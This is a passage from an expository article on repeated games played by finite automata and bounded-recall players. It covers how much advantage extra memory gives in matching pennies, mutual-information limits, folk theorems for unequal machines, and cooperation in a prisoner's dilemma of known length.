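The idea also works for players with bounded recall. Lehrer proved in 1988 that a player with longer recall gains almost nothing unless its recall is exponentially longer than its opponent's. In Neyman's proof of this result, the player with shorter recall again plays a random cycle, and it finds its place in the cycle from its own recent actions. A player that recalls 40 rounds can play almost any random cycle of 10,000 coin flips, because the chance that some stretch of 40 flips appears twice in the cycle is less than 1 in 10,000.

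### From states to memory

Ben-Porath also shows that the exact way of measuring size matters little. For example, one could count a machine's arrows instead of its states. With two actions there are two arrows for every state, and the theorem still holds. Ben-Porath's extension covers any measure for which converting to states, or back, increases the number only moderately. (The logarithm of the converted number must stay below a polynomial in the logarithm of the original.)

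Measuring memory in bits is a much bigger change. A device with b bits of working memory can have up to 2^b states. *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata* (Peretz 2013) defines an automaton's space as the logarithm of its number of states. If the smaller player has b bits and the larger player has B bits, then k = 2^b and log₂ m = B, so the condition that (log m)/k goes to 0 becomes B/2^b goes to 0.

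In these terms, a machine with k² states has twice as much memory as one with k states, and a machine with k³ states has three times as much. The theorem rules out a lasting gain from any such multiple. It also rules out a gain from b² bits, or from b^100 bits, once b is large enough.

A smaller player with 40 bits (five bytes) of working memory has 2^40 states, or about 1.1 trillion. In matching pennies, the formula for the expected loss gives at most 0.00001 per round against an opponent with 80 bits, and at most about 0.01 against an opponent with 10 megabytes.

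To be sure of predicting this player in the long run, the opponent needs far more memory. If the smaller player has k states, Neyman and Spencer's threshold for matching pennies is about 2^k states, which takes k bits of memory. A player with 40 bits of memory has 2^40 states, so its opponent needs about 2^40 bits, or about 137 gigabytes. The table gives the same conversion for other sizes.

| Smaller player's memory | Its number of states | Memory for guaranteed prediction |
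|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 128 bytes |
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 131 kilobytes |
| 30 bits | about 1.1 billion | 134 megabytes |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 137 gigabytes |
| 50 bits | about 1.1 quadrillion | 141 terabytes |

### The table of coins that a count of states leaves out

On these figures, a machine with five bytes of memory can hold off one with many megabytes, but the five bytes only record the smaller machine's position in its cycle. At each position the machine must also show the right coin. Since the coins are random, there is almost never a rule for producing them that is much shorter than the full list. The machine's wiring must therefore contain a table with one random entry for each of its 2^40 states. This table takes up 137 gigabytes, which a count of states does not include.

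A short program could beat this defence using about as much storage as the defence itself. It would record the first 2^40 coins, then show the opposite of each one as the cycle repeats. If only an upper limit n on the cycle's length were known, the program could record 2n coins instead, since Peretz proves that the first 2n terms determine any sequence whose cycle is no longer than n. Both players would then store the smaller player's entire sequence, but only storage that changes during play adds to the number of states. The larger player's copy adds states because it has to be written during play, while the smaller player's copy is fixed before the game starts and adds none.

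The larger player's size also leaves out its wiring. A program that copies a cycle fails against machines that react to what it does. Neyman's machine predicts those as well, but it needs a table of random guesses with more than 2^k entries. When k is 2^40, the number of entries has over 300 billion digits, which is too many entries for any physical device to store. The 137 gigabytes therefore measures only the working memory needed for guaranteed prediction, not the resources needed to build the predictor.

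Some researchers count both kinds of storage. In *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines*, Chen and Tang (2015) describe a strategy as a function that takes the opponent's last action and the stored bits, and returns the player's next action and the new bits. They define the strategy's size as the storage needed to evaluate this function plus the number of bits needed to specify it. A longer paper with the same title, by Chen, Tang and Wang (2017), explains that both count because an agent needs room for the description of its rule as well as for its calculations. By this measure, the smaller player with a random cycle of 2^40 coins has a size of at least 137 gigabytes, and the 40 bits that record its position add almost nothing to that.

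A k-state machine's transitions can hold more randomness than a random cycle uses. The cycle's randomness comes only from k coin flips, or k bits. Choosing the transitions at random too raises the total to about k log₂ k bits, which for k = 1,000 is about 10,000 bits instead of 1,000. A machine that ignores the other player's actions can't use the extra randomness, because it can only repeat a cycle of at most k actions. Gossner and colleagues show that a machine that reacts to those actions can use it, and can then remain unpredictable for about k log k rounds.

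They also prove that no k-state machine can do much better. For an observer who sees and remembers every round, the total uncertainty about the machine's actions over the whole game is at most about k log₂ k bits when each player has two actions. If the machine repeats a random cycle of 1,000 coin flips, such an observer can predict every action after the first pass. From then on, the smaller player is safe only because its opponent has too few states to store what it has seen.

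## How much advantage lies in between, and how long it takes to gain

A larger player with 2^(k/2) states falls between these two cases. Against a random cycle of k coins, it can carry k/2 bits from one pass to the next, enough to record every other coin. If it did so, it would win the recorded rounds and break even in the rest, so the smaller player would lose 0.5 per round.

A player without enough memory to record every coin does better by recording a little about all of them than by recording some of them exactly. With only k/3 bits, it can divide the cycle into groups of three coins and record which side came up more often in each group. On the next pass, it predicts that side in all three rounds. It wins all three when the coins agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and two otherwise. It is therefore right 75 percent of the time, and the smaller player loses an average of 0.5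 per round. If it used the same k/3 bits to record every third coin exactly, the smaller player would lose only 0.33 per round.

### A limit in bits per round

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a player guesses the outcome of a fair coin flip and is wrong with probability δ, whichever side came up. Without the guess, the uncertainty about the coin is 1 bit. Given the guess, it is the Shannon entropy H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1−δ) log₂(1−δ). The mutual information between the guess and the coin is the difference, 1 − H(δ). It is 0 if the guess is right half the time, only 0.19 bits if it is right 75 percent of the time, and 1 bit if it is always right.

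The larger machine begins each pass through the random cycle in one of m states, which holds at most log₂ m bits about the k coins, and the coins it sees during the pass give no information about later ones. The larger player's actions during a pass can therefore carry at most log₂ m bits about the coins played in the same rounds, an average of (log₂ m)/k bits per round. Neyman and Spencer use this bound to show that a larger player below the full-prediction threshold must sometimes fail to predict a coin.

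In matching pennies, a larger player that is wrong in a share δ of the rounds takes 1 − 2δ per round from the smaller player. The bound requires 1 − H(δ) to be at most (log₂ m)/k, which gives these limits:

| Bits per round | Larger player's states if k = 100 | Coins predicted, at most | Smaller player's loss per round, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 68% | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 34 million | 79% | 0.57 |
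| 0.5 | 1.1 quadrillion | 89% | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | about 4 × 10^22 | 96% | 0.92 |
| 1 | about 10^30 | 100% | 1 |

The larger player gains the most from the first fraction of a bit per round. Going from 0 to 0.1 bits per round can gain it 0.37, while going from 0.9 to 1 gains it less than 0.03.

For small advantages, these limits agree with the simpler formula √(2 ln m / k), which also gives 0.37 at 0.1 bits. At 0.5 bits it gives 0.83 instead of 0.78, and at 0.75 bits it gives more than 1, so it sets no limit there.

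### Reaching the limit against a fixed cycle

In *Learning Effectiveness and Memory Size*, Neyman (2008) proved that the larger player can get arbitrarily close to these limits if k is large enough and the smaller player's machine ignores its opponent, so that it only repeats a cycle.

Peretz explains that the larger player can prepare a list of coin sequences such that every possible sequence is close to one on the list. It needs to remember only which entry is closest to the cycle it has seen. The majority rule for three coins uses a list with two entries, three heads and three tails, and every sequence of three coins differs from one of them in at most one place. For long sequences, a list of about 2^((1−H(δ))k) entries is enough for every sequence of k coins to differ from some entry in at most a fraction δ of places. The larger player therefore needs to remember about 1 − H(δ) bits per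 coin, which matches the limit.

The machine doesn't have room to record all k coins, which it would need to do to find the closest entry for a whole cycle. In Peretz's version of the proof, the machine works through the cycle in blocks of about √k coins. It records each block exactly, then replaces it with the closest entry on a shorter list before starting the next. With k = 10,000 and 0.5 bits per coin, there are 100 blocks of 100 coins, and the machine never needs much more than 5,000 bits for the finished blocks and 100 for the block in progress. After one pass through the cycle, it plays the best replies to its compressed copy forever.

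This takes one pass if the larger player knows the length of the cycle. If it knows only that the cycle has at most n coins, it has to find out where the cycle repeats. Neyman's machine does this with a randomized method in a constant times n log n rounds. Peretz found a fixed machine that completes the whole process in about 4n rounds. It looks for a large divisor of the cycle's length, which takes much less memory than finding the exact length and is enough for the compression to work.

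Neyman's *Recent Developments in Learning and Competition with Finite Automata (Extended Abstract)* (2006) gives the limiting payoff for any zero-sum stage game when the smaller player's machine ignores its opponent. The smaller player chooses the proportions in which it plays its actions. The larger player then chooses how to correlate its own actions with them, subject to the cap on mutual information. The limit is the best average payoff the smaller player can secure this way. It stays the same even if the larger machine has a clock and can randomize during play.

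In some games the advantage stops growing well before the threshold for full prediction. For example, suppose the smaller player in matching pennies has a third action, with which it loses 0.5 whatever the other player does. By Neyman's formula, it should keep tossing coins as long as it loses less than 0.5 per round by doing so, which is the case below 0.19 bits per round. Beyond this point it should always take the third action, and more states don't increase the larger player's advantage.

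### Opponents that react

The limits in the table still hold if the smaller player can react to its opponent, because it can always play a random cycle instead. But by reacting, it might lose less than those limits.

The difficulty is that each mistake by the larger player can send a reacting machine to a state outside its usual path. At 0.5 bits per round, the larger player is wrong in at least 11 rounds out of 100. Neyman and Spencer's proof works only close to the threshold, where mistakes are rare.

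In 1997, Neyman conjectured that if (log m)/k approaches a fixed positive number as both machines grow, the value of G(k, m) approaches a limit that depends only on that number and the stage game. He also conjectured that this limit changes continuously with the number, except possibly at one point. At such a point, an arbitrarily small change in the exponent, say from 2^(0.499k) to 2^(0.501k) states, would change the smaller player's average payoff by a fixed amount.

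Neyman and Spencer have since ruled out a jump at the full-prediction threshold. In matching pennies, any jump must therefore lie strictly between 0 and 1 bit per round. They still listed the rest of the conjecture as open in 2008. In 2006, Neyman had asked whether the values in this range converge and, if so, to what. An answer was known only for the case where the smaller player ignores its opponent.

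### How many rounds prediction takes

All these results concern averages over endless play, where the time spent learning doesn't matter. That time does matter when the number of rounds is limited, and even a player with unlimited memory needs time to find out which machine it is facing.

Suppose such a player keeps a list of all k-state strategies and crosses off those that don't fit what it has seen. In each round of matching pennies, it predicts the coin that most of the remaining strategies would show. If the prediction is wrong, it crosses off at least half of the remaining strategies. If the list starts with N strategies, the player can therefore be wrong at most log₂ N times, however long the game lasts. For k = 10, Gossner and colleagues' count of machines gives at most 2.8 × 10^17 strategies, so the player loses at most 57 rounds.

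For larger machines, log₂ N grows roughly as k log₂ k. Each state has two arrows, one for each coin the opponent may show. Each arrow can lead to any of the k states, so it takes log₂ k bits to specify one arrow and 2k log₂ k bits to specify all 2k of them. About half of these bits only distinguish machines that are identical except for how their states are numbered, which leaves about k log₂ k bits. The actions and some smaller terms add a few more bits per state.

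The table gives the most rounds an unlimited player can lose to a k-state machine, and the game length that guarantees the player an average of at least 0.9 per round.

| k | Rounds lost, at most | Length of game for an average of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 57 | 1,140 |
| 100 | 910 | 18,200 |
| 1,000 | about 12,400 | about 248,000 |
| 10,000 | about 157,000 | about 3.1 million |

Neyman and Okada proved the general result for a player limited to k states against an unrestricted opponent in *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (2000). If the number of rounds T grows faster than k log k, the value of the T-round game approaches the pure maxmin. Neyman and Spencer note that the opponent doesn't have to be unlimited. In matching pennies, for example, slightly more than 2^T states are enough, because a machine of that size can record every coin the other player shows.

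A k-state machine can hold out for much longer than k rounds only by reacting to its opponent. *On finite strategy sets for finitely repeated zero-sum games* (O'Connell and Stearns, 2003) instead limits the number of strategies. The restricted player may choose any K strategies, however complicated, and then picks one of them at random. It can play optimally using only strategies that ignore the opponent's moves.

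### Is k log k rounds also necessary?

Neyman conjectured that if the number of rounds is much smaller than k log k, even an unlimited opponent will gain almost nothing.

For games of at most k rounds this is certainly true, since the smaller player can toss a fresh coin for every round. In longer games, an unlimited opponent breaks even on the first pass through a random cycle and wins every round afterwards, so the smaller player loses an average of 0.5 per round in a game of 2k rounds and 0.9 in a game of 10k rounds. According to the conjecture, some other way of drawing a k-state machine brings both losses down to 0 as k grows.

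Neyman and Spencer still described this as a conjecture in 2008. The later finding by Gossner and colleagues, that a reacting machine can stay unpredictable for about k log k rounds, comes close to it. But this requires the other player to repeat a suitable sequence, which need be no longer than a constant times log k. The smaller player can't count on its opponent to do that. If the opponent shows heads every time, for example, a k-state machine starts repeating itself within k rounds. Proving the conjecture would require a random choice of machine that stays unpredictable whatever the opponent does.

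A larger player with limited memory may take much longer to gain its advantage than one with unlimited memory. A failed block gives Neyman's machine of random blocks almost no information, so against a ten-state opponent it may need about 10,000 blocks on average, losing one round in each. The unlimited player loses at most 57 rounds to the same opponent. Neyman and Spencer haven't worked out how long prediction takes for machines close to the full-prediction threshold.

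### Players who remember only the last few rounds

Lehrer's 1988 theorem, that longer recall gives a player almost no advantage unless it is exponentially longer than the opponent's, also concerns infinitely repeated games. For finitely repeated games, Neyman proved that if a player recalls the last n rounds, even an opponent who remembers everything gains almost nothing until the number of rounds exceeds some exponential function of n.

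As in endless play, the player draws a long random sequence of coins and uses its own last n coins to find its place in the sequence. In the first n rounds, it fills in the missing coins with made-up past coins specified by the strategy. The method works as long as no run of n coins appears twice in the sequence.

A repeat is unlikely for a very long time. If n = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion possible runs. A sequence of 100,000 coins has about 5 billion pairs of places where the same run could appear, so the probability of any repeat is less than 1 in 200. So the player can show 100,000 fresh coins while remembering only the last 40 rounds. By the same calculation, a player who remembers the last 100 rounds can show 100 trillion.

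This protection ends once the game is long enough. Neyman conjectured that the unrestricted player can predict almost everything in a game of some longer exponential length, and pointed out that this would follow from the k log k result that Neyman and Okada later proved. With two actions each, a machine needs at most 4^n states to recall n rounds, so a game much longer than 4^n · n rounds is long enough. For n = 40, however, 4^n is about 10^24, so there is an enormous gap between 100,000 and the length known to be enough.

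Neyman asked what the value is inside this gap, when the length of the game is a given exponential function of the recall. Peretz (2012), in *The strategic value of recall*, answered with an explicit formula for the limiting value in terms of the stage game, the number of rounds and the players' recall.

A player can also stay safe indefinitely if its recall grows during the game, and the growth can be very slow. Neyman and Okada show in *Growth of Strategy Sets* that, for some constant K, recalling the last K log t rounds at round t is enough to prevent even an opponent that remembers the whole game from gaining anything in the long run. If K were 3, with logarithms to base 2, the player would need to remember 60 rounds at round 1,000,000 and 90 at round 1 billion.

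Extra memory becomes valuable when the opponent has drawn its strategy at random and the player has to find out which one it is facing. This is compatible with Press and Dyson's well-known 2012 result that remembering more than one's opponent brings no strategic edge, as described in the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025). Their result concerns play against a given opponent with a short memory, where some equally short-memoried strategy does as well as any longer one, just as a larger player needs only k states to beat a known k-state machine.

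### Two players against a third

With three players, a much smaller difference in memory can matter, because two of them can coordinate against a third who cannot follow what they are doing. In an example from Neyman, players 1 and 2 try to keep player 3's payoff low. The table shows player 3's payoffs.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 chooses A | Player 3 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| top, left | 0 | 8 |
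| top, right | 4 | 8 |
| bottom, left | 8 | 4 |
| bottom, right | 8 | 0 |

If players 1 and 2 randomize independently, they can't hold player 3 below an average of 5. They can hold player 3 to an average of 4, whichever choice player 3 makes, by coordinating so that they play top with left half the time and bottom with right the other half. But this works only if player 3 can't predict which pair comes next.

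Players 1 and 2 can do so with a fixed sequence of pairs that looks random. Each builds its own part of the sequence into its machine, so they don't need to communicate during play. As in two-player games, a k-state machine can't follow a suitable sequence whose length grows faster than k log k. Players 1 and 2 therefore need only somewhat more than k log k states each, although a single opponent with so few states would gain almost nothing against player 3.

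In *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, Bavly and Peretz (2019) studied the same kind of coordination between players with bounded recall. They proved that the amount of coordination is at most proportional to the ratio of the coordinating players' recall to their target's. If players 1 and 2 can recall only a small fraction of the rounds that player 3 can, they have to act almost independently, and player 3 can secure nearly 5.

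## Unequal machines in games where both sides can gain

In matching pennies, a player can use extra states only to win what the other player loses. When both players can gain, they can also agree on how to play, and each needs a threat that keeps the other to the agreement. The size of the machines determines which threats work.

### Agreements backed by threats

Suppose two players in the prisoner's dilemma repeat a schedule of three rounds. Both cooperate in the first two rounds, then player 1 defects while player 2 cooperates in the third. Player 1 averages about 3.67 per round and player 2 averages 2. Player 2 would get more in any single round by defecting, so it needs an incentive to follow the schedule.

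Four states on each side are enough to enforce the schedule. Three states carry it out, and in the fourth the machine defects forever. If either player departs from the schedule, the other player's machine enters its fourth state. The player who departed gains at most a few points in that round and averages no more than 1 afterwards. Since one round doesn't affect an average over endless play, neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy, which makes the pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium.

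A player's punishment level is the lowest average payoff to which the others can hold it after it departs from an agreement. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 for both players. By the folk theorem, unlimited players can get in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that give each player at least its punishment level. Payoffs are feasible if they are a weighted average of the cells in the stage game's table, so that some schedule of moves produces them exactly or as closely as one likes.

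Limits on machine size can change the punishment levels. While player 2 is punishing player 1, only player 1's payoffs matter, so they are in effect playing a zero-sum game. The zero-sum results therefore show which punishments are effective, as Neyman points out. Each stage game yields two of these zero-sum games, one for each player's payoffs.

If one player's machine is only moderately larger than the other's, so that (log m)/k goes to 0, both punishment levels approach those of unlimited players. Ben-Porath concludes that the set of equilibrium payoffs then approaches that of the ordinary folk theorem. In the proof, each machine has one part that carries out the agreement and another that punishes. The punishing part repeats a cycle of actions drawn at random from the mixed strategy that hurts the opponent most.

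Neyman and Spencer show that when the gap in machine size is exponential, the smaller player's level falls to its pure maxmin. The larger player's level rises to the lowest payoff the smaller player can force on it when the larger player sees each action before replying. The equilibrium payoffs approach the set of feasible payoffs that give each player at least its new level.

### A game with three actions

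In the following game, each player chooses heads (H), tails (T) or a third action, S. The smaller player gets 1 when the actions match and −1 otherwise. The larger player gets 1 when one player chooses heads and the other tails, or when both choose S, and −1 otherwise. The first number in each cell is the smaller player's payoff.

| | Larger player: H | Larger player: T | Larger player: S |
|---|---|---|---|
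| **Smaller player: H** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | −1, −1 |
| **Smaller player: T** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| **Smaller player: S** | −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

With only heads and tails, this game would be matching pennies, but the third action lets both players win. The table contains all four combinations of 1 and −1, so any pair of average payoffs between −1 and 1 is feasible.

For players of similar size, both punishment levels are −1/3. If either player chooses each of the three actions with probability 1/3, the other gets 1 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, whatever it does.

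In one agreement that favours the smaller player, the players alternate between both choosing S and both showing heads. The smaller player gets 1 in every round, while the larger player alternates between 1 and −1 and averages 0. The larger player could do better in the second round of each pair by showing tails.

Suppose the smaller player has 1,000 states and the larger player has a million. The smaller player uses two states for the agreement and the other 998 for a random cycle of the three actions, which it starts if the larger player breaks the agreement. The limit for matching pennies, √(2 ln m / k), also applies here, so the larger player would then average at most 0.17 more than −1/3, or about −0.17. It therefore keeps to the agreement, which gives it 0.

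This threat fails against an exponentially larger player, because every action in the punishing cycle has a reply that gives the larger player 1. If the smaller player has ten states, Neyman's machine of random blocks needs about 30 million states to secure the larger player an average of more than 0.98, whatever the smaller player does. A larger player with that many states therefore has no reason to accept 0.

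The larger player can also use its predictions to punish the smaller player. It can answer every action with one that doesn't match, so the smaller player's level falls to −1.

| | Similar sizes | Exponential gap |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller player's punishment level | −1/3 | −1 |
| Larger player's punishment level | −1/3 | 1 |
| Smaller player's payoff in equilibrium | −1/3 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Larger player's payoff in equilibrium | −1/3 to 1 | 1 |

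With an exponential gap, the larger player thus gets 1 in the limit in every equilibrium, but the smaller player's payoff can be anything from −1 to 1. In the best equilibrium for the smaller player, both choose S in every round and both get 1. In the worst, the smaller player shows heads and the larger player shows tails in every round, so the smaller player gets −1. The smaller player can't do better by changing strategy, since the larger player would predict the new choices and mismatch them too. If the players alternate between these two outcomes, the smaller player averages 0.

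The larger player needs fewer states to hold the smaller player's payoff close to −1 than to secure a payoff of 1 for itself. To punish the smaller player, it can answer heads with tails, and tails or S with heads. It only has to guess between two replies, so about 512,000 states are enough for k = 10. To get 1 for itself, it has to find the right reply out of three, which takes 30 million states. As k grows, a larger player with 2.5^k states can push the smaller player down to −1 but can't secure 1 for itself.

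For still smaller advantages, Neyman and Spencer's folk theorem depends on the open conjecture that the zero-sum values converge, but we can still limit the payoff the larger player can secure. If it has 0.5 bits of memory for each round of the smaller player's cycle, then by the calculation used for coins, a random cycle of three actions holds it to at most about 0.48. An agreement that gives the larger player 0.5 is therefore safe, but one that gives it 0 may not be.

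### Why the gap doesn't matter in the prisoner's dilemma

Both changes in the three-action game occur because the smaller player has to hide its next action to protect itself and to punish its opponent. If a stage game requires hiding for neither purpose, an exponential gap in size has no effect.

The prisoner's dilemma is such a game, because defection is the best action whatever the other player does. A player who always defects gets at least 1, even if the opponent knows this in advance, and holds the opponent to at most 1. A one-state machine can always defect, so the two punishment levels are 1 for machines of every size.

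The four-state machines with the three-round schedule therefore remain an equilibrium if one player may use a trillion states and the other only four. The same schedule with the roles reversed, which gives 3.67 to player 2, is also an equilibrium. In the most unequal agreements that the folk theorem allows, one player averages about 4.33 and the other 1. Either player can get the 4.33, regardless of who may use more states. These results assume endless play; in a game of known length, states also help a player count rounds.

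### When it pays to be rigid

The folk theorem allows a wide range of payoffs, but some of the equilibria rest on threats that would lower the threatening player's own payoff if carried out. In the three-action game, suppose the agreement gives the smaller player −1, but it chooses S in every round instead. To punish it, the larger player has to show heads or tails, and then both get −1. The larger player would get 1 if it chose S too. A smaller player that expects its opponent to adapt can therefore pick the machine that always chooses S and get 1 in every round.

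Gilboa and Samet studied this kind of advantage, which they called "the tyranny of the weak", in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (1989). In their model, one player must use a machine with any finite number of states, and the other can use any strategy. The machine must be connected, meaning that the opponent can steer it from any state to any other. Gilboa and Samet prove that the unbounded player has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well in the long run as any other, whichever connected machine it faces.

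Such a strategy can work in stages. In the first stage, the unbounded player assumes that the machine has one state, in the second that it has at most two, and so on. In each stage, the player tries actions until it knows how a machine of that size would respond from then on, then plays the most profitable cycle for much longer. Once the assumed size reaches the true size, every stage ends with the best possible cycle. The experiments take up a shrinking share of the rounds, so they don't lower the average.

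This works only if no experiment does lasting damage. Consider a machine that cooperates forever if the opponent cooperates in round 1 and otherwise defects forever, and a second machine that cooperates forever only if the opponent defects in round 1. No strategy is best against both, because the unbounded player must choose its first action before it knows which machine it faces. Neither machine is connected, so Gilboa and Samet's condition excludes them.

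Fortnow and Whang call such strategies "vengeful" in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*. They allow vengeful strategies but give the unbounded player a grace period, by comparing its strategy only with others that take the same actions during some initial number of rounds. They show that a single computable strategy is eventually dominant, by this weaker standard, against every finite machine.

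Having a dominant strategy can hurt the unbounded player, because it makes that player's behaviour predictable. The bounded player can work out how its opponent will adapt to each machine and choose the one that gives itself the highest payoff. Gilboa and Samet show that in some games this lets the bounded player "blackmail" the unbounded one.

A machine with four states can do this in the prisoner's dilemma. It defects in its first three states and cooperates in the fourth. In each of the first three, it moves to the next state if the opponent cooperates and returns to the first if the opponent defects. From the fourth state, it always returns to the first. In effect, the opponent must cooperate for three rounds in a row to get one round in which it can exploit the machine. The table shows the best reply.

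| State | Machine | Unbounded player | Machine's payoff | Unbounded player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | defects | cooperates | 5 | 0 |
| 4 | cooperates | defects | 0 | 5 |
| **Average** | | | **3.75** | **1.25** |

The unbounded player could refuse and defect in every round, but it would then get only 1 per round. It does better by giving in, and the machine then gets more than the 3 per round it would get from mutual cooperation. But the machine has to leave its opponent more than the 1 per round that always defecting would bring, so even with many more states the machine can't average more than about 4.33.

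Blackmail also requires an opponent that gives in. If two of these four-state machines meet, both defect in round 1, both go back to the start, and both get 1 forever. If the opponent could visibly commit to a machine that never gives in, the blackmailer would have no reason to make the demand. If the blackmailer could change its machine during play, the opponent might hold out in the hope of a better offer. The advantage therefore comes from committing first, and a small machine has it only because its opponent is free to adapt.

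In a zero-sum game, the machine can't gain by offering the unbounded player an attractive payoff, because it loses whatever the unbounded player gains. Gilboa and Samet prove that in such a game the unbounded player can drive the machine's long-run payoff down to its pure maxmin, even if the machine isn't connected.

The opponent also has to discover how to get the machine to cooperate, which can take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine for the prisoner's dilemma that defects until the opponent has played one particular sequence of actions. It then cooperates for as long as the opponent defects. With 21 states, the sequence can be 20 actions long. Whatever search method the opponent uses, it will miss at least one sequence of that length in the first 2^20 (about a million) rounds. Each additional state doubles this number.

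Matching pennies allows much faster learning. Whichever side of the coin the opponent shows, a player's best reply wins 1, so a machine can't hold back a reward until its opponent finds the right sequence of moves. Fortnow and Whang show that a player can learn to win against any finite machine in a number of rounds that grows polynomially with the machine's size.

### Agreements among three players

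With three or more players, a punishment level also depends on how well the punishers can coordinate, so Ben-Porath's theorem for moderately unequal sizes gives only a range for it. Any feasible payoffs can be equilibrium payoffs in the limit if each player gets more than the level to which the others can hold it by randomizing independently. No equilibrium can give a player less than it can secure by randomizing on its own. These two levels are equal in two-player games, but in Neyman's game where players 1 and 2 punish player 3, the first is 5 and the second is 4.

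An agreement in that game can fall in between. Players 1 and 2 alternate between top with right and bottom with left, while player 3 chooses A in the first case and B in the second. Player 3 gets 4 in every round. Players 1 and 2 take turns getting 8 and 0, so each also averages 4. But player 3 can get 8 in any round by switching its choice. If players 1 and 2 can only punish it independently, it can deviate and still average 5, so the agreement fails.

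The agreement becomes possible if one of the punishers has much more memory than player 3. In Neyman's proof, one punisher plays a random cycle, and the other records the cycle during the first pass and then coordinates with it. Suppose players 1 and 3 have a million states each, and player 2 has a little over 1,000 bits of memory. Player 1 repeats a random cycle of 1,000 actions, half top and half bottom on average. From the second pass on, player 2 plays left when player 1 plays top and right when player 1 plays bottom.

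Player 3 observes all of this, but it has too few states to follow the cycle. It is in a position like that of the larger machine facing a random cycle in matching pennies, with stakes of 4 instead of 1. By the same formula, it averages at most about 4.67. If player 2 has ten times as much memory, the cycle can be 10,000 actions long, and player 3 gets at most about 4.21. Therefore, as the machines grow, agreements that give each player close to 4 become equilibria.

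Punishers with bounded recall can sometimes coordinate even when they recall no more rounds than their target. According to *Limits of correlation in repeated games with bounded memory*, two players who each recall k rounds can follow a sequence of about 2k coordinated pairs of actions that looks random to anyone who sees fewer than 2k rounds of it. Peretz showed in 2013 that punishers can coordinate even against a target with many times their recall if player 1 has enough copies of one action. The copies have the same payoffs, but they let each recalled round carry more information.

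The target also recalls its own actions, so it can defend itself by choosing actions that record what the others did earlier. But an action that makes a good record may be a poor reply, and the other players also see these actions and might use them to coordinate better. Bavly and Peretz's limit on coordination relies on a strategy for the target that doesn't help the others in this way.

### Two machines that act like a larger one

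Punishers that only repeat their parts of a fixed sequence each need somewhat more than n log n states against a target with n states. Gossner and colleagues show that two machines that react to each other need fewer.

A machine that ignores the other players never uses more than one arrow from each state. When two machines react to each other, each can leave the same state by different arrows on different visits, so both can use the extra randomness in their transitions.

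Gossner and colleagues use the additional arrows to make two machines with m states each jump together. The machines step through the same long list of planned actions. At certain points, both take an action other than the planned one, which sends them to a new place in the list. The jumps come in a random order, so the pair can produce a random-looking sequence about m log m rounds long, up to a constant factor that depends on the kind of coordination. In this respect, the pair acts like a single machine with about m log m states.

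Two punishers can therefore use a fixed pair of machines to hold a target with n states to its coordinated punishment level, provided m grows faster than n. They no longer need the additional factor of log n. In Neyman's game, this lowers player 3's payoff to 4.

If the two punishers can also draw their machines jointly at random before play, they can do the same to a target much larger than they are. It is enough for the target's memory in bits to grow more slowly than m log m, where m is the number of states each punisher has. For punishers with 1,000 states each, m log₂ m is about 10,000 bits, whereas about 1,000 bits are enough to predict a single machine of that size in matching pennies.

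A target with enough memory can still predict both punishers almost all the time. Gossner and colleagues prove that, when each player has two actions, a little over 6m log₂ m bits are enough in the limit, which for m = 1,000 would be about 60,000 bits. In Neyman's game, the target would then get close to 8 per round, twice what it gets when the coordination stays hidden.

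## Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of known length

In the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, extra states bring no advantage, because a two-state machine can already threaten to defect forever. The threat works because a player who defects always has more to lose in later rounds. If both players know that the game lasts 100 rounds, the threat weakens as the end approaches and is worthless in round 100, so it matters whether a player's machine can count that far.

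### Backward induction

In round 100, nothing a player does can affect later play, so both defect, as they would in a single game. In round 99, each knows that the other will defect in round 100 whatever happens now. Cooperation can't earn a reward, so they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to round 98, and so on back to round 1. Game theorists call this backward induction. Each player ends up with 100 points, when each could have had 300 by cooperating throughout.

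Threats of punishment can't sustain cooperation in this game. Suppose two players agree to cooperate in some rounds, and consider the last round in which either would cooperate. After that round, both defect and get 1 point per round. A player who was supposed to cooperate in that round gains at least 1 point by defecting instead, and no later punishment can push it below the 1 point per round it would have got anyway. So no agreement that includes any cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Neyman notes that this remains true if the players can coordinate through shared random signals or a mediator, although people in experiments do sometimes cooperate.

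The argument requires each player to know the number of rounds, to know that the other knows it, and so on without end. According to *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, even a very small departure from this common knowledge makes cooperation possible. Limits on machine size make cooperation possible even when the length is common knowledge.

### Counting to the last round

A machine that cooperates at first and first defects in round t needs t states. While its opponent cooperates, it receives the same input in every round, so if it were in the same state in two of the first t − 1 rounds, it would repeat the same cycle of cooperating states and never defect. It therefore needs t − 1 different cooperating states and one more state to defect.

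Suppose one player uses the grim trigger, so that any defection ends cooperation for good. An opponent who first defects in round t gets 3 in each earlier round, 5 in round t and at most 1 in each later round. With 100 rounds, the opponent's total is at most 3(t − 1) + 5 + (100 − t) = 2t + 102.

| First defection | States needed | Total over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 104 |
| Round 60 | 60 | 222 |
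| Round 98 | 98 | 298 |
| Round 99 | 99 | 300 |
| Round 100 | 100 | 302 |
| Never | 1 | 300 |

In a 100-round game against a grim trigger, which cooperates until its opponent defects and then always defects, a player can beat steady cooperation only by defecting in the last round. This takes 100 states, because the player has to count the rounds. If neither player can have more than 99 states, two grim triggers are therefore in equilibrium, and both players cooperate throughout. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) generalizes this result to players with at least two states but fewer states than rounds.

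The exact limit depends on the payoffs. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 5.5 instead of 5, a 99-state machine would get 300.5 by defecting in round 99, so the limit would have to be 98.

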